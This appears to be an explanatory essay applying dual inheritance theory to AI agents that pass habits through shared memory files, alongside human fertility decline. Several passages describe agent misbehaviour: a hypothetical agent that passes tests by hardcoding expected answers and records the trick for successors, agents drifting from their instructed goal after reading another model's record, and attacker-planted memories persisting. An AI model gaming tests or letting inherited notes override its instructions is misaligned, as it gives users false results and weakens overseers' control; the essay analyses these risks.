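# Cultural drift among AI agents that share memory, and what dual inheritance theory predicts about it

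## Two channels of inheritance, in people and in AI agents

Dual inheritance theory holds that human behaviour evolves through two interacting channels, genes and socially learned culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces its mathematical form to books by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981) and Boyd and Richerson (1985). People learn from many others besides their parents, so habits can spread in ways that genes cannot. A population can also settle on habits that selection on genes would not have produced.

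AI agents built on language models also seem to have a second channel. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay fixed, but the notes, memory files and prompts that agents leave for one another change from run to run. Experiments are needed to test whether these texts can lead agents away from the behaviour that training rewarded, as culture can lead people away from the behaviour that genetic selection favours.

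### Genes and culture

In *Culture Is Essential*, the opening chapter of their 2005 book *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd define culture as any information that people get from one another by teaching, imitation or other social means, and that can affect how they behave. This includes skills, tools, beliefs, values and words, but not what a person works out alone. A cultural trait is a single item of culture, such as a habit, belief, word or rule.

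Their everyday example is bitter medicine. Many plants contain poisons, and natural selection has made those chemicals taste bitter to the animals that might eat them. Humans also treat the taste as a warning. Willow bark is bitter too, but the salicylic acid in it has medicinal value. At some point a healer noticed this, other people learned it from the healer, and eventually whole populations were taking the remedy despite its taste. More people had come to believe in the remedy, while the genes behind the taste had stayed the same. Nobody could explain that change by studying one person and one plant.

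The channels interact. Genes gave people brains that can learn from others and tastes that make some ideas easier to accept. Culture in turn affects which genes spread. For example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood became more common where people took up dairying.

In humans, genes pass only from parent to child, but cultural traits can also pass between other people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard names for these routes. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, oblique transmission is learning from other members of the previous generation, and horizontal transmission is learning from one's own generation. People also copy selectively, which is called biased transmission. They may favour a trait because of its content, because it is common, or because of who holds it.

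Biases of this kind can work against the genes. Beliefs that bring prestige and wealth in modern societies may also lead people to have fewer children, Richerson and Boyd point out, and such beliefs spread anyway because others imitate the prestigious. Genetic fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants, goes down while the belief gains ground. (The models that show when this can happen come in the next section.)

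### What an agent keeps and what it loses

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the output scored well on whatever the training rewarded. An agent is a language model inside software, often called a harness, that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web, or opening and editing files.

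*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where such a system can hold information. The weights hold a compressed version of the training data and do not change in ordinary use. The context holds the text the model is currently processing, such as instructions, the conversation so far and files it has opened. Logs, documents and profiles are stored outside the model, and the software feeds parts of them back into later prompts.

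When a run ends, only the context disappears, but the context held the run's own experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a function without memory, so nothing passes from one call to the next unless someone puts it into the next prompt. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. The practical consequence appears in an agent's instruction file reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026): "'Mental notes' don't survive session restarts. Files do."

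Shared memory is any text that one agent writes and another later reads. The later agent may be the same model with the same weights, but it counts as another agent because it starts with an empty context. A generation of agents is therefore a set of runs that start from the weights alone and then read what earlier runs wrote.

Deployed products already work this way to varying degrees. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found designs ranging from no lasting memory to elaborate storage systems. Two of these agents, Cline and Gemini CLI, save rules in files that they load into future sessions. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dreaming" (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026), a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns, and edits the memories that later agents will read. A person can approve the edits first or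 let them take effect automatically.

Agents can also find a channel that nobody told them about. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for labelled entries. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation. The prompts described the store to each agent as its own scratch space and never mentioned other agents or sharing, yet in some runs the agents succeeded jointly, and only through the store. This is horizontal transmission, between agents of the same generation.

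### How a note becomes a habit

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a programmer who tells the agent to "always use pnpm, not npm" (two rival programs for installing JavaScript packages). The agent saves the preference in a folder of plain-text notes, and its context is lost when the session ends. When the next session starts, the software loads the index of those notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the agent can open the full note from there. It then installs packages with pnpm without being told again. Its weights haven't changed, so it would lose the habit if the note were deleted.

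The transmission is imperfect. Anthropic warns that Claude treats such notes as context rather than enforced settings, and may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably agents act on notes. They ran four pairings of coding agent and model on 438 real programming tasks, with and without a file of project notes. Agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task on average when the notes named it, and fewer than 0.01 times when they did not. Some of that gap may come from the projects themselves, since a project whose notes name uv presumably uses it. But agents also used more project-specific tools when the notes were present than when the experimenters had removed them, which suggests that the notes caused at least part of the gap.

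The same experiment also found, less expectedly, that the notes did not generally help. Files that a model had written raised costs by 20 and 23 percent on the two sets of tasks, with no significant change in the share of tasks solved. So a note can establish a habit that doesn't improve results. This matters because if agents adopted only notes that helped them, shared memory would be unlikely to lead them astray.

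In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), agents wrote at most one voluntary note in each of five runs, although the instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, even though the store held four relevant notes. When the software put notes straight into the context, agents used them within seconds, and one later replaced an outdated note. These are only a handful of runs, but they suggest that the second channel may work only as well as the software that delivers it to agents, whereas people pick up culture without anyone arranging it.

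### The proposed correspondence

The comparison between people and agents pairs four things.

| In people | In AI agents | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Weights | Inheritance that one lifetime, or one run, leaves as it was |
| Culture | Shared memory | What newcomers learn from others and can pass on |
| Genetic fitness | Training objective | The standard that shaped the genes or the weights |
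| Human generation | Generation of agents | The newcomers who inherit through both channels |

The training objective is what training actually rewarded, which need not be what anyone hoped it would reward.

This correspondence is a tentative hypothesis. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues note in *Machine Culture* that researchers still debate how far to take the analogy between genes and culture even in humans. Richerson and Boyd do not think culture must come in discrete units or be copied faithfully. The table could also be filled in differently. *TerraLingua* (2026) explicitly invokes dual inheritance theory to describe a simulated world in which language-model agents gather energy, reproduce, die and leave written artifacts behind. Its biological channel, however, is the agents' survival and reproduction, not their weights. The weights usually stay frozen, so the paper looks for lasting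 change in the artifacts. The comparison is also weaker because genes change over generations under selection, whereas any number of generations of agents may use the same weights. A later section discusses this problem.

Dual inheritance theory has to predict which notes will spread through a population of agents over several generations, and whether a note can spread while lowering performance on the training objective. An agent obeying a note isn't evidence for the theory, because instruction-following is enough to explain it.

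### Two meanings of "drift"

Evolutionary theorists and AI safety researchers both write about drift, and they mean different things by it.

In evolutionary theory, drift is change in how common a trait is that happens by chance. Suppose ten agents share a memory and five of them use the package manager pnpm. Ten new agents then each copy the habit of one predecessor, picked at random. The odds that exactly five of the new agents use pnpm are only about one in four, so its share will probably rise or fall even though no agent prefers or avoids it. The share typically changes by about 16 percentage points with ten agents and 1.6 points with a thousand. Hahn and Bentley, in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, found that the popularity of baby names in the United States over the twentieth century fits a similar model, in which parents copy one another at random.

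In AI safety, drift means departure from a goal, whatever the cause. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the context, sets profit as the goal, while messages during the simulation press the agents to favour low emissions instead. The newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps almost without lapses, but an older model, GPT-4o-mini, did not. The experimenters then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with the record of that run in their context. Two models that had been steady on their own, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally drifted further in the same direction.

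"Chance drift" is an unambiguous name for what happens to baby names. "Divergence" means a lasting movement of behaviour away from the training objective or the instructions, as in the hedge fund example. Chance drift can cause divergence, but so can a strong, predictable bias.

### Divergence from what?

An agent's behaviour can depart from its training objective, its task instructions, or the intentions of the model's developers. It may depart from one of these without departing from the others.

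An agent whose training rewarded code that passes tests might be told to repair a fault, find that it can pass the tests by writing in the expected answers, and record the trick in a memory file. Later agents read the file and do the same. They disobey their instructions and do what no developer wanted, but they have not moved away from the training objective, since the trick earns the full reward. Brinkmann and colleagues mention a related danger, that training on human feedback could spread highly believable myths. If people reward what convinces them, they will also reward convincing falsehoods.

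The reverse also happens in a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, set in a hospital emergency room. The system prompt tells the agent to put insured patients first, and the pressure is to treat the sickest first. An agent that gives in to the pressure has diverged from its instructions, but most developers would probably prefer it to one that follows them.

If training happened to reward long answers, a note to keep answers short could still spread from agent to agent. The shorter answers would have scored lower in training, even if every user and developer was happy with them.

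The instructions are the easiest standard to check, because experimenters usually write them. Developers rarely publish their training rewards in full, so researchers often have to infer that agents diverged from the training objective.

### Four questions for each case

The cases in the later sections range from human birth rates to models trained on other models' text. Four questions make them comparable.

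1. Did behaviour change?
2. Did the change persist into later agents (or, in the human case, later generations)?
3. What moved it: chance drift, biased transmission, copying bias or selection?
4. Was it contrary to the objective, and by which of the standards above?

The third and hardest is copying bias, a tendency of copying errors to run in one direction, as when each agent that rewrites a note makes it a little more cautious. A trait can then change steadily without selection, and the result looks much like the effect of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which the better half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on one model, but the design could not rule out the rewriting of strategies as the cause. The remedy is to add a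 neutral condition, which has copying and variation but no selection, so that any change there must have another cause.

The hedge-fund experiment provides answers to only some of these questions. Models that had pursued only profit stopped doing so after reading another model's record. The change lasted through one handover and the next ten steps, but no third agent took over from the second. The inherited record caused the change. There was no selection among rival records, because the experimenters supplied only one. The change went against the instructions, but the experimenters had no measure of the training objective.

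## How a learned habit can spread although selection works against it

A childless person can still teach a habit to a neighbour's children, so a habit can spread even if people who have it have fewer children as a result. Whether it spreads depends on how many fewer children they have and how many people they pass the habit to. Much of the mathematics of dual inheritance theory compares these two effects.

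### Where the theory came from

Public claims that genes determine intelligence led two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, to develop the first mathematical models of how traits pass by learning, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (2024), a history that Feldman wrote with Fogarty, Kandler and others. They published two models in 1973. In one, learners took a trait partly from their parents and partly from random members of the group. They used the other, which combined genes with parental teaching, to work out how alike relatives should be. This mattered to the debate over intelligence because children get both genes and habits from their parents, so a family resemblance does not by itself show which of the two produced it.

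*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book treated two kinds of selection separately. Natural selection acts against a trait when its carriers die sooner or leave fewer offspring than other people. Cultural selection acts when learners take up one trait more readily than another. The two can act in opposite directions.

Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, added psychology to the study of cultural evolution. In their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, they examined how learners choose what to copy and how they change it afterwards. *Not by Genes Alone*, published in 2005, presents the argument without the equations.

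Learning from non-parents plays a large part in all of these models, and fieldwork is needed to measure how large a part it plays in real life. In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza studied how the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin, acquire practical skills. They estimated that teaching by parents was extremely important, and Fogarty and colleagues note that later studies found the same. But *When to retire* (2026) cites evidence that people learn much of what they know after early childhood from unrelated adults. Both findings can be right if small children learn mostly at home.

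Who people learn from affects how fast a culture can change. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) reports that in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models, a culture that passes mainly from parent to child stays rather static, and change is fastest when one person teaches many. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* reports a similar pattern in animals, where habits learned from peers can be highly changeable and habits learned from parents can be very stable.

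### How learners choose

Suppose the farmers of a village grow two kinds of maize, white and yellow, and every young farmer has to settle on one.

A farmer may start with the family's maize, try another variety, and keep whichever did better. Boyd and Richerson call this guided variation. Learners change what they took from others based on their own experience, then pass on the changed version. Even if nobody prefers one teacher to another, the village's maize can shift towards whichever variety does better in the farmers' own trials. Guided variation therefore tends to keep culture useful, provided that people can tell what works.

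Other young farmers choose among the examples around them. Content bias is a preference for something in the trait itself, as when yellow maize spreads because it tastes sweeter. A farmer who copies whoever had the largest harvest shows payoff bias. Prestige bias is copying people whom others respect, such as the headman, whether or not the respect has anything to do with maize. A learner often can't tell which of the headman's habits made him successful, and may copy the headman's style of hat as well as his choice of seed. Richerson and Boyd (2005) say in *Not By Genes Alone* that they have no idea how many distinct varieties of prestige bias there might be.

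Conformist bias is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share alone would lead to. If seven farmers in ten grow yellow maize, a learner who copied one of them at random would choose yellow 70 percent of the time. A conformist chooses it more often than that. Boyd and Richerson's formula for a trait with share p is

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p′ is the share in the next generation and D is the strength of the conformity, from 0 to 1. With D at 0.5, yellow maize rises from 70 to 74 percent in one generation. Had it started at 30 percent, it would have fallen to about 26. Conformity therefore holds back any new habit, good or bad, and protects whatever is already common.

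The way agents pass on lessons through notes closely resembles guided variation. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes inherited memory as Lamarckian, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Successors receive an agent's lessons directly, without the mixing that dilutes a parent's genes. The paper adds that a memory planted by an attacker can persist in the same way and shape how later agents behave.

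### Cost against spread

A simplified model shows how a costly habit can spread. Let p be the share of people who have the habit, and suppose each of them leaves 1 − s times as many offspring as anyone else, so that s measures the cost. A belief in small families would be one example. Children start out like their parents, with the habit or without it. Its share among them is

pₛ = p(1 − s)/(1 − sp)

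The top line counts the carriers' children and the bottom line counts everybody's.

The children without the habit then meet other people. Each takes it up with probability βpₛ. More carriers mean more chances to pick the habit up, and β (beta) measures how readily people do so. The share in the new generation is

p′ = pₛ + βpₛ(1 − pₛ)

For example, 100 people in a population of 1,000 might have the habit, with s = 0.2 and β = 0.4. If the other 900 people leave one child each, the carriers leave 80 children in total, and the habit's share drops from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. But each of the 900 children of non-carriers then takes up the habit with probability 0.4 × 0.082, or about 3.3 percent, which adds 29 carriers. The new generation has 109 carriers among 980 people, so the habit's share has risen to 11.2 percent even though the population has shrunk.

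While the habit is rare, each generation multiplies its share of the population by very nearly (1 − s)(1 + β), so it spreads if that product exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so the habit's share grows by 12 percent a generation even though selection works against it. A habit that starts with 1 percent of the population passes one half in the 37th generation and nine tenths in the 47th. Eventually everyone has it and leaves a fifth fewer offspring than they would without it. Selection can no longer reverse this, because no one without the habit remains to have more children than those with it.

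If β is zero, the habit passes only from parent to child, and a rare habit loses 20 percent of its share every generation. Learning from non-parents is therefore necessary for a habit to spread when selection works against it, but it isn't enough. In the models of *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, a child copies its parent with probability v and otherwise copies a random adult. Random adults include people who never had children, so copying them undoes part of the effect of selection. With v at one half and s at 0.2, a rare habit still shrinks, by 10 percent a generation instead of 20. It grows only if carriers persuade others to adopt it more often than others persuade them to drop it. In the simplified model, β stands for that surplus.

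*Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* writes out both directions. Suppose carriers convert others at rate a, others convert carriers back at rate b, people die at rate d, and every newcomer starts without the trait. The carriers' share x then changes at the rate

(a − b)x(1 − x) − dx

A rare trait spreads only if a − b is larger than d. Its frequency then settles at 1 − d/(a − b), because newcomers keep arriving without the trait. If the surplus of conversions is twice the death rate, half the population ends up with the trait. The paper focuses mainly on traits that raise a by changing how their carriers behave towards others, such as a religious duty to seek converts.

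Sometimes a trait's harm helps it to spread. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* cites an argument by Tanaka and colleagues that the medical treatments that spread are not always the most effective. In their model, a patient who takes a useless remedy stays ill longer and so keeps taking it, which means more people see it in use.

### The same arithmetic for agents' notes

With agents, it is simplest to count notes. Let p be the share of notes that contain some habit, such as skipping a slow set of tests, and let s be the share of those notes removed in review, by a person or a program. Review leaves the other notes alone, so the formula for pₛ is unchanged. β measures how readily an agent that inherited a note without the habit picks it up from other notes and writes it into its own. The title of *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent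 Systems* (2026) also compares review with selection, specifically the artificial selection that breeders practice.

With no review, s is zero, and any positive β is enough for the habit to spread.

Among humans, a habit that leads people to have fewer children partly limits its own spread, since some of the children who would have learned it at home are never born. A habit that lowers an agent's score on the training objective has no such limit, because training fixed the weights before the habit existed, and the note recording it stays in the folder until someone or something deletes it. So how much harm a habit does can be unrelated to how strongly selection acts against it.

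To stop a rare habit from spreading, review has to remove at least β/(1 + β) of the notes that contain it, which is 29 percent when β is 0.4. But β rises with the number of notes each agent reads. Suppose an agent reads five notes besides its own and has a 30 percent chance of picking up the habit from each note that contains it. While the habit is rare, β is then about 1.5, and review has to remove 60 percent of the notes that contain it. A shared store that every agent reads in full may therefore need much stricter review than notes that pass from one agent to the next.

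Habits are also harder to remove than to keep out. With β at 0.4, a reviewer who deletes a third of the notes that contain a habit will keep it from spreading if it is rare. If more than 60 percent of the notes already contain it, the habit will fill the folder despite the same rate of deletion, because there are few clean notes to replace the deleted ones.

These figures depend on β, which will differ between habits and between AI models. They also assume that review catches the same fraction of bad notes every time. That is doubtful for a habit that looks sensible when written down, as harmful working habits often do.

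### Change by chance

The calculations above leave out chance drift. To model it, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman borrowed the Wright–Fisher model, a standard tool in genetics. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* starts from the simplest cultural form of this model, which is the random copying in the earlier package-manager example.

One way to measure variety is the probability that two people picked at random have different versions of a trait. Suppose all learners copy from N models. Two learners hit on the same model with probability 1/N, and then they are alike. Otherwise they copied different models, who were as likely to differ as any two people of their own generation. Variety therefore shrinks by 1/N a generation on average, and after t generations the fraction left is

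(1 − 1/N)ᵗ

With 20 models, about 36 percent of the variety remains after 20 generations (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), compared with 98 percent with a thousand models.

The strength of drift depends on how many people others copy, which may be far fewer than the whole population. Population geneticists call this number the effective population size. A thousand agents that all read the same 20 notes lose variety as fast as 20 agents would.

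Copying errors and inventions restore variety. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* sets out the standard result, in which the balance between lost and new variety depends on 2Nμ, where N is the effective size and μ (mu) is the probability that an act of copying produces a new version. If one copy in a hundred is a new version, two people picked at random will have the same version about 71 percent of the time when N is 20, and about 5 percent when N is 1,000.

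If no new versions of a habit appear, one of the existing versions eventually replaces the others, and each version's chance of doing so equals its starting share. So if two groups each start evenly split between two habits and never mix, they will end up with different habits half the time. A difference between groups is therefore poor evidence that either habit suited its group.

A habit that grows on average can also die out by chance. Suppose one person starts the habit from the worked example, which grows by an average of 12 percent a generation. Some carriers will pass it to nobody and others to two or three people. If those numbers vary as independent random events usually do (a Poisson distribution), the habit dies out about four times in five. Most habits that could have taken over despite selection against them would therefore disappear before anyone noticed them.

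### A simulation with two separate stores

Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, simulated a population in which genes and culture could diverge. Their agents were simple programs, not language models, that lived on a network of food sites. Each had a genome that encoded a long route through the network, with instructions for gathering food, breeding and learning along the way. At birth, the agent copied sections of its genome into a second store as one-day plans. It could change these plans during its life, but not its genome. Every morning it chose the plan expected to yield the most food for the least energy.

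The simulation had three kinds of agent. Breeders could not learn. Learners could try out altered versions of their own plans. Socializers could do that too, and when two of them socialized at the same site, they swapped slightly altered copies of the plans they had used that day. The experimenters ran the simulation 130 times, starting each run with a hundred random agents and stopping it after 5,000 days.

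About 54 percent of breeders and learners had children, compared with 36 percent of socializers. Among the socializers, instructions to breed kept accumulating in the genomes but disappeared from the day plans, in many agents completely. Breeding takes energy and brings in no food, so plans without it looked more efficient, and agents passed them to each other. In 21 of 100 runs with socializers, every agent died and the run ended early. This never happened with breeders or learners. In a companion paper, *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence*, Marriott and Chebib (2016) attribute the extinctions to a culture of celibacy that can wipe out the population if it becomes dominant.

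The outcome depended heavily on the rule for choosing plans. The experimenters could have made agents value breeding but chose a rule that ignored it, so the simulation shows that culture can work against the genes but gives little evidence of how often it would. The comparison with the learners is still informative, because they used the same rule and could improve their own plans, yet had children about as often as the breeders did. A learner's improvements were lost when it died, and plans that left breeding out built up only when agents shared them.

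Marriott and Chebib also propose that this kind of divergence requires separate stores for genes and culture. They may be right, but their simulation does not test this, because all three kinds of agent had separate stores. It also had no neutral condition in which agents chose among the swapped plans at random, so it is hard to say how much of the loss of breeding came from choosing efficient plans and how much from random changes made in copying.

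### The leash

The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a leash. He and Charles Lumsden later proposed "a tight linkage between genetic evolution and cultural history" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). On this view, people who readily take up harmful habits leave fewer descendants, so over many generations selection should produce minds that resist such habits, and culture could stray only slightly from what selection favors.

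John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that much of what looks like transmitted culture isn't transmitted. Jukeboxes that all held the same records and were programmed to select one by location would play one tune in Brazil and another in England, though none had copied its neighbour. Local conditions may likewise bring out different behaviour in people who share the same evolved psychology. Even when people do learn from one another, that psychology shapes what they take in. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer found an example in the elaborate ghost beliefs of the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. A Fang child who learns that ghosts are sentient does not also have to learn that they can see and want things, because the child's mind supplies those assumptions.

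This objection is about the value of β in the simplified model, not the arithmetic. If genes shaped the minds that decide what to adopt, β should be low, or even negative, for precisely those habits that have a high s.

Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, accept much of this, including that all learning needs a rich inborn psychology and that ideas do not pass directly from one mind to another. But they argue that no mind could filter culture reliably, and they use the kayak as an example. Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could reach seven knots in rough, freezing water. A young Aleut can tell that a boat leaks, but he can't work out for himself the best frame, the best skin, or the season in which to take the skin. He would learn little from the one or two changes he could try. He does best to build what his father and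 cousins build, with small adjustments.

A mind that can learn to build kayaks in the Arctic and find water in the Kalahari has to be general, and general learning makes more mistakes than learning specialized for one task. People benefit from other people's knowledge by accepting most of it on trust, so they also accept some harmful beliefs. Selection can reduce this trust, but it can't remove it without also removing the benefit.

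Selection might preserve a rule for copying others even if it leads people to adopt a harmful habit. Suppose people who follow a rule such as "do as successful people do" pick up ten habits. Nine of them each raise the number of offspring by 5 percent, and the tenth lowers it by 20 percent. Together, the ten habits multiply a person's offspring by 1.05⁹ × 0.8, or about 1.24. People who follow the rule leave more descendants than people who don't, so genes that favour the rule spread, and the harmful habit spreads too.

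This reply shows that the leash can be long, but not that it is long for any particular habit. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) modelled an imaginary species that could learn either from others or by trial. He concluded that the dispute couldn't be settled on principle, because natural selection produces forms of copying that keep behaviour close to what genetic fitness alone would favour in some conditions but not in others. (In his model, copying does not raise the population's average fitness, a result now known as Rogers' paradox.) The question therefore has to be settled habit by habit, and in 2005 there were few such studies. Richerson and Boyd called culture "a very big dog on the end of our leash", but they also wrote that the strength of the various forces was scarcely known in concrete cases.

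Training constrains agents in a similar way, by shaping which notes a model will act on. A model trained to refuse to cheat should have a low β for notes that recommend cheating. But here too, training can't cover every note in advance, and a model that has learned to respect a project's written conventions will probably respect a bad one if the harm is hard to see from inside a single task.

### Five predictions

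1. Spread between non-relatives lets costly traits grow. A costly habit should shrink if it passes only from parent to child. It can grow if others copy it as well, provided that its carriers win over more people than they lose. With agents, an experimenter could give some runs only one predecessor's notes and others a common store, with equally strict review, and see whether a habit that dies out in the former grows in the latter.

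2. Individuals copy more when learning alone is costly. In Rogers's model, if the environment has a one in ten chance of being disturbed each generation and copying is free, raising the cost of individual learning from 20 to 50 percent of its benefit raises the share of copiers from 56 to 89 percent. Agents should likewise rely more on notes when attempts are expensive or results are hard to check. This prediction is less secure for agents, because it assumes that something has tuned the learner to weigh those costs. In people natural selection could do that, whereas in agents it would have to come from training or from the instructions.

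3. Copying few models causes random change and differences between groups. Populations that start out alike should drift apart, in no consistent direction, and do so faster when fewer notes reach the next generation. If repeated runs all move the same way, chance drift can't be the main cause.

4. Biased copying moves traits towards what learners readily accept. Here separate groups should become more alike, even from different starting points, because the same preferences act on all of them. Theorists call one version of this cultural attraction, in which learners rebuild what they hear into a more familiar form. Among agents with the same weights the pull should be strong, and agents built on a different model may be pulled somewhere else.

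5. Culture feeds back on the slower channel. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, examine the hypothesis that culture, which normally evolves faster than genes, has played a leading role in genetic evolution. Something of the kind happened in Marriott and Chebib's simulation, where the socializers' generations succeeded one another about half as fast as the breeders' and so slowed genetic change. For agents, the prediction can hold only if developers later train a model on the notes, or on behaviour that the notes produced.

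## Falling birth rates as the human test case

The world's total fertility rate fell from about 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole life at a given year's birth rates. Colleran (2016) points out in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that the field's founding texts already used this decline as their standard example of culture leading people away from genetic fitness.

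The decline began about 200 years ago and reached different regions at different times. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a fall from more than four children per woman to around two, and date the start of Africa's decline to about three decades before they wrote. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a world rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Africa, at 4.0, is the only region still above the level at which a population replaces itself, according to Pew Research Center.

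That replacement level is about 2.1 in a rich country and closer to 2.2 worldwide, because more children die young in poor countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility has probably already fallen below it. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the UN's central projection puts that drop two decades away.

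Chance drift is unlikely to explain the fall in birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries, and 219 of the country-specific trends point downwards, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Countries influence one another, so their trends are not independent, but random copying would still have produced many more upward trends.

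Families shrank as they grew richer, which is odd because wealthier men in many pre-industrial societies had more children. In 1986 Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies no longer used their resources to have more children, and evolutionary biologists have argued about the reason ever since.

### Copying people with careers

Richerson and Boyd argue that modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, and that these jobs bring high pay and respect. "Accordingly, competition for such roles is fierce," they write in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. People who delay marriage and children to study and work have an advantage in getting these jobs. Others then imitate those who succeed, and Richerson and Boyd conclude that family size will drop as their values spread.

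Colleran notes that most people can become parents, but a company has only one chief executive. Someone who wins such a position is visible to far more people than a parent is. Teachers are an even clearer case, because they pass on the value of education to other people's children year after year and are themselves examples of people who stayed in education.

In this account, birth rates can fall without anyone wanting a small family. A young woman may copy a respected teacher's ambition and long training, and so have fewer children. This bears on the argument that evolved minds should resist harmful habits, because someone who would reject advice to have few children might still accept advice to stay at university, when the effect on family size comes years later and nobody mentions it.

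Having two children instead of four is a large reproductive loss. It makes s 0.5, and in the simplified model of the previous section a rare habit then spreads only if β is above 1. Parents can't raise β that high, but teachers and other visible people might. Colleran describes a model by Kendal and colleagues with a similar result, in which preferences for contraception can spread against strong natural selection as long as people learn a great deal from their peers and do not conform too strongly to a large-family norm.

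The recent evidence fits the prestige account less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the fall in birth rates has come mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, who are not the people competing for executive jobs. They argue that none of the usual explanations accounts for this, and conjecture that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. A defender of the prestige account could reply that this is a late stage of the process it describes. In a model by Borenstein and colleagues, groups with little schooling adopt small families from better-educated neighbours, and do so at a lower level of education than they would need to reach on their own. That is possible, but the recent pattern gives the account little support if the account can be made to fit opposite patterns after the fact.

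Most of these models also assume that high-status people have fewer children. Colleran objects that this leaves out why they do.

### Fewer relatives to listen to

Lesley Newson and three colleagues proposed a different cause in 2005. Relatives, unlike friends, have a genetic interest in one another's children, so they should speak slightly more in favour of having children. When people leave home for school and work, relatives make up a smaller share of their contacts, so people hear less encouragement to have children. On this account, birth rates can fall even if nobody admires or imitates successful people.

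Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) tested the assumption about relatives in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*. They asked 379 women to read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman whether to have a baby. The older woman was Nicola's mother in half of the stories and a friend in the other half. Participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion.

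When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds of favouring pregnancy were less than a third as high among women who had played the mother as among those who had played the friend. When her situation was easy, the odds were about twice as high among the "mothers", but this difference was not statistically significant. So the clearest effect was that "mothers" discouraged a risky pregnancy. This fits a concern for a daughter's reproductive success, but the theory also requires that relatives encourage births in good conditions, and the evidence for that was weak. The written replies, which come closest to what people would say to one another, did not differ reliably between the two roles.

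Newson and colleagues also built a model to find out how much a small bias could do. It has one norm for large families and one for small. Let p be the share of people who hold the large-family norm, and let A be the weight of a parent in a young person's upbringing, with 1 − A left for an unrelated adult. Parents sometimes teach the large-family norm even if they hold the other one, and unrelated adults sometimes do the reverse. If both biases have the same strength B, the share after one generation of teaching is

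p′ = p + B(A − p)

Each generation therefore moves the share of people with the large-family norm a fraction B of the way towards A. The share settles at 90 percent if parents have nine tenths of the influence, and at 20 percent if they have one fifth. Natural selection raises both figures, because people with the norm have more children. With B at 0.1 and a 10 percent advantage in offspring, the share settles at about 95 and 43 percent instead, so selection reduces the fall but doesn't prevent it.

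With B at 0.1 and no selection, though, the model is too slow to match the fall in fertility. It takes between six and seven generations to get halfway to the new level, while world fertility fell by more than half in about two and a half. To get halfway in two generations, B would have to be nearly 0.3, which is no longer a weak bias. The model allows only one round of teaching per generation, but people go on talking about children well into adulthood, so the real process could be faster. The role-play experiment gives no estimate of B.

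Relatives may also matter because they help raise children. The anthropologist Paul Turke suggested in 1989 that couples have fewer children when they can't count on this help. Colleran notes that relatives' influence on fertility varies a great deal from place to place, so it is risky to assume that family talk always favours births.

### Small families as an investment

Having a small family may not reduce parents' genetic fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can give each one more schooling and a larger inheritance than parents with seven can. If those advantages lasted, the children and grandchildren of small families might eventually leave more descendants than those of large families. Falling birth rates would then not be an example of culture working against genetic fitness.

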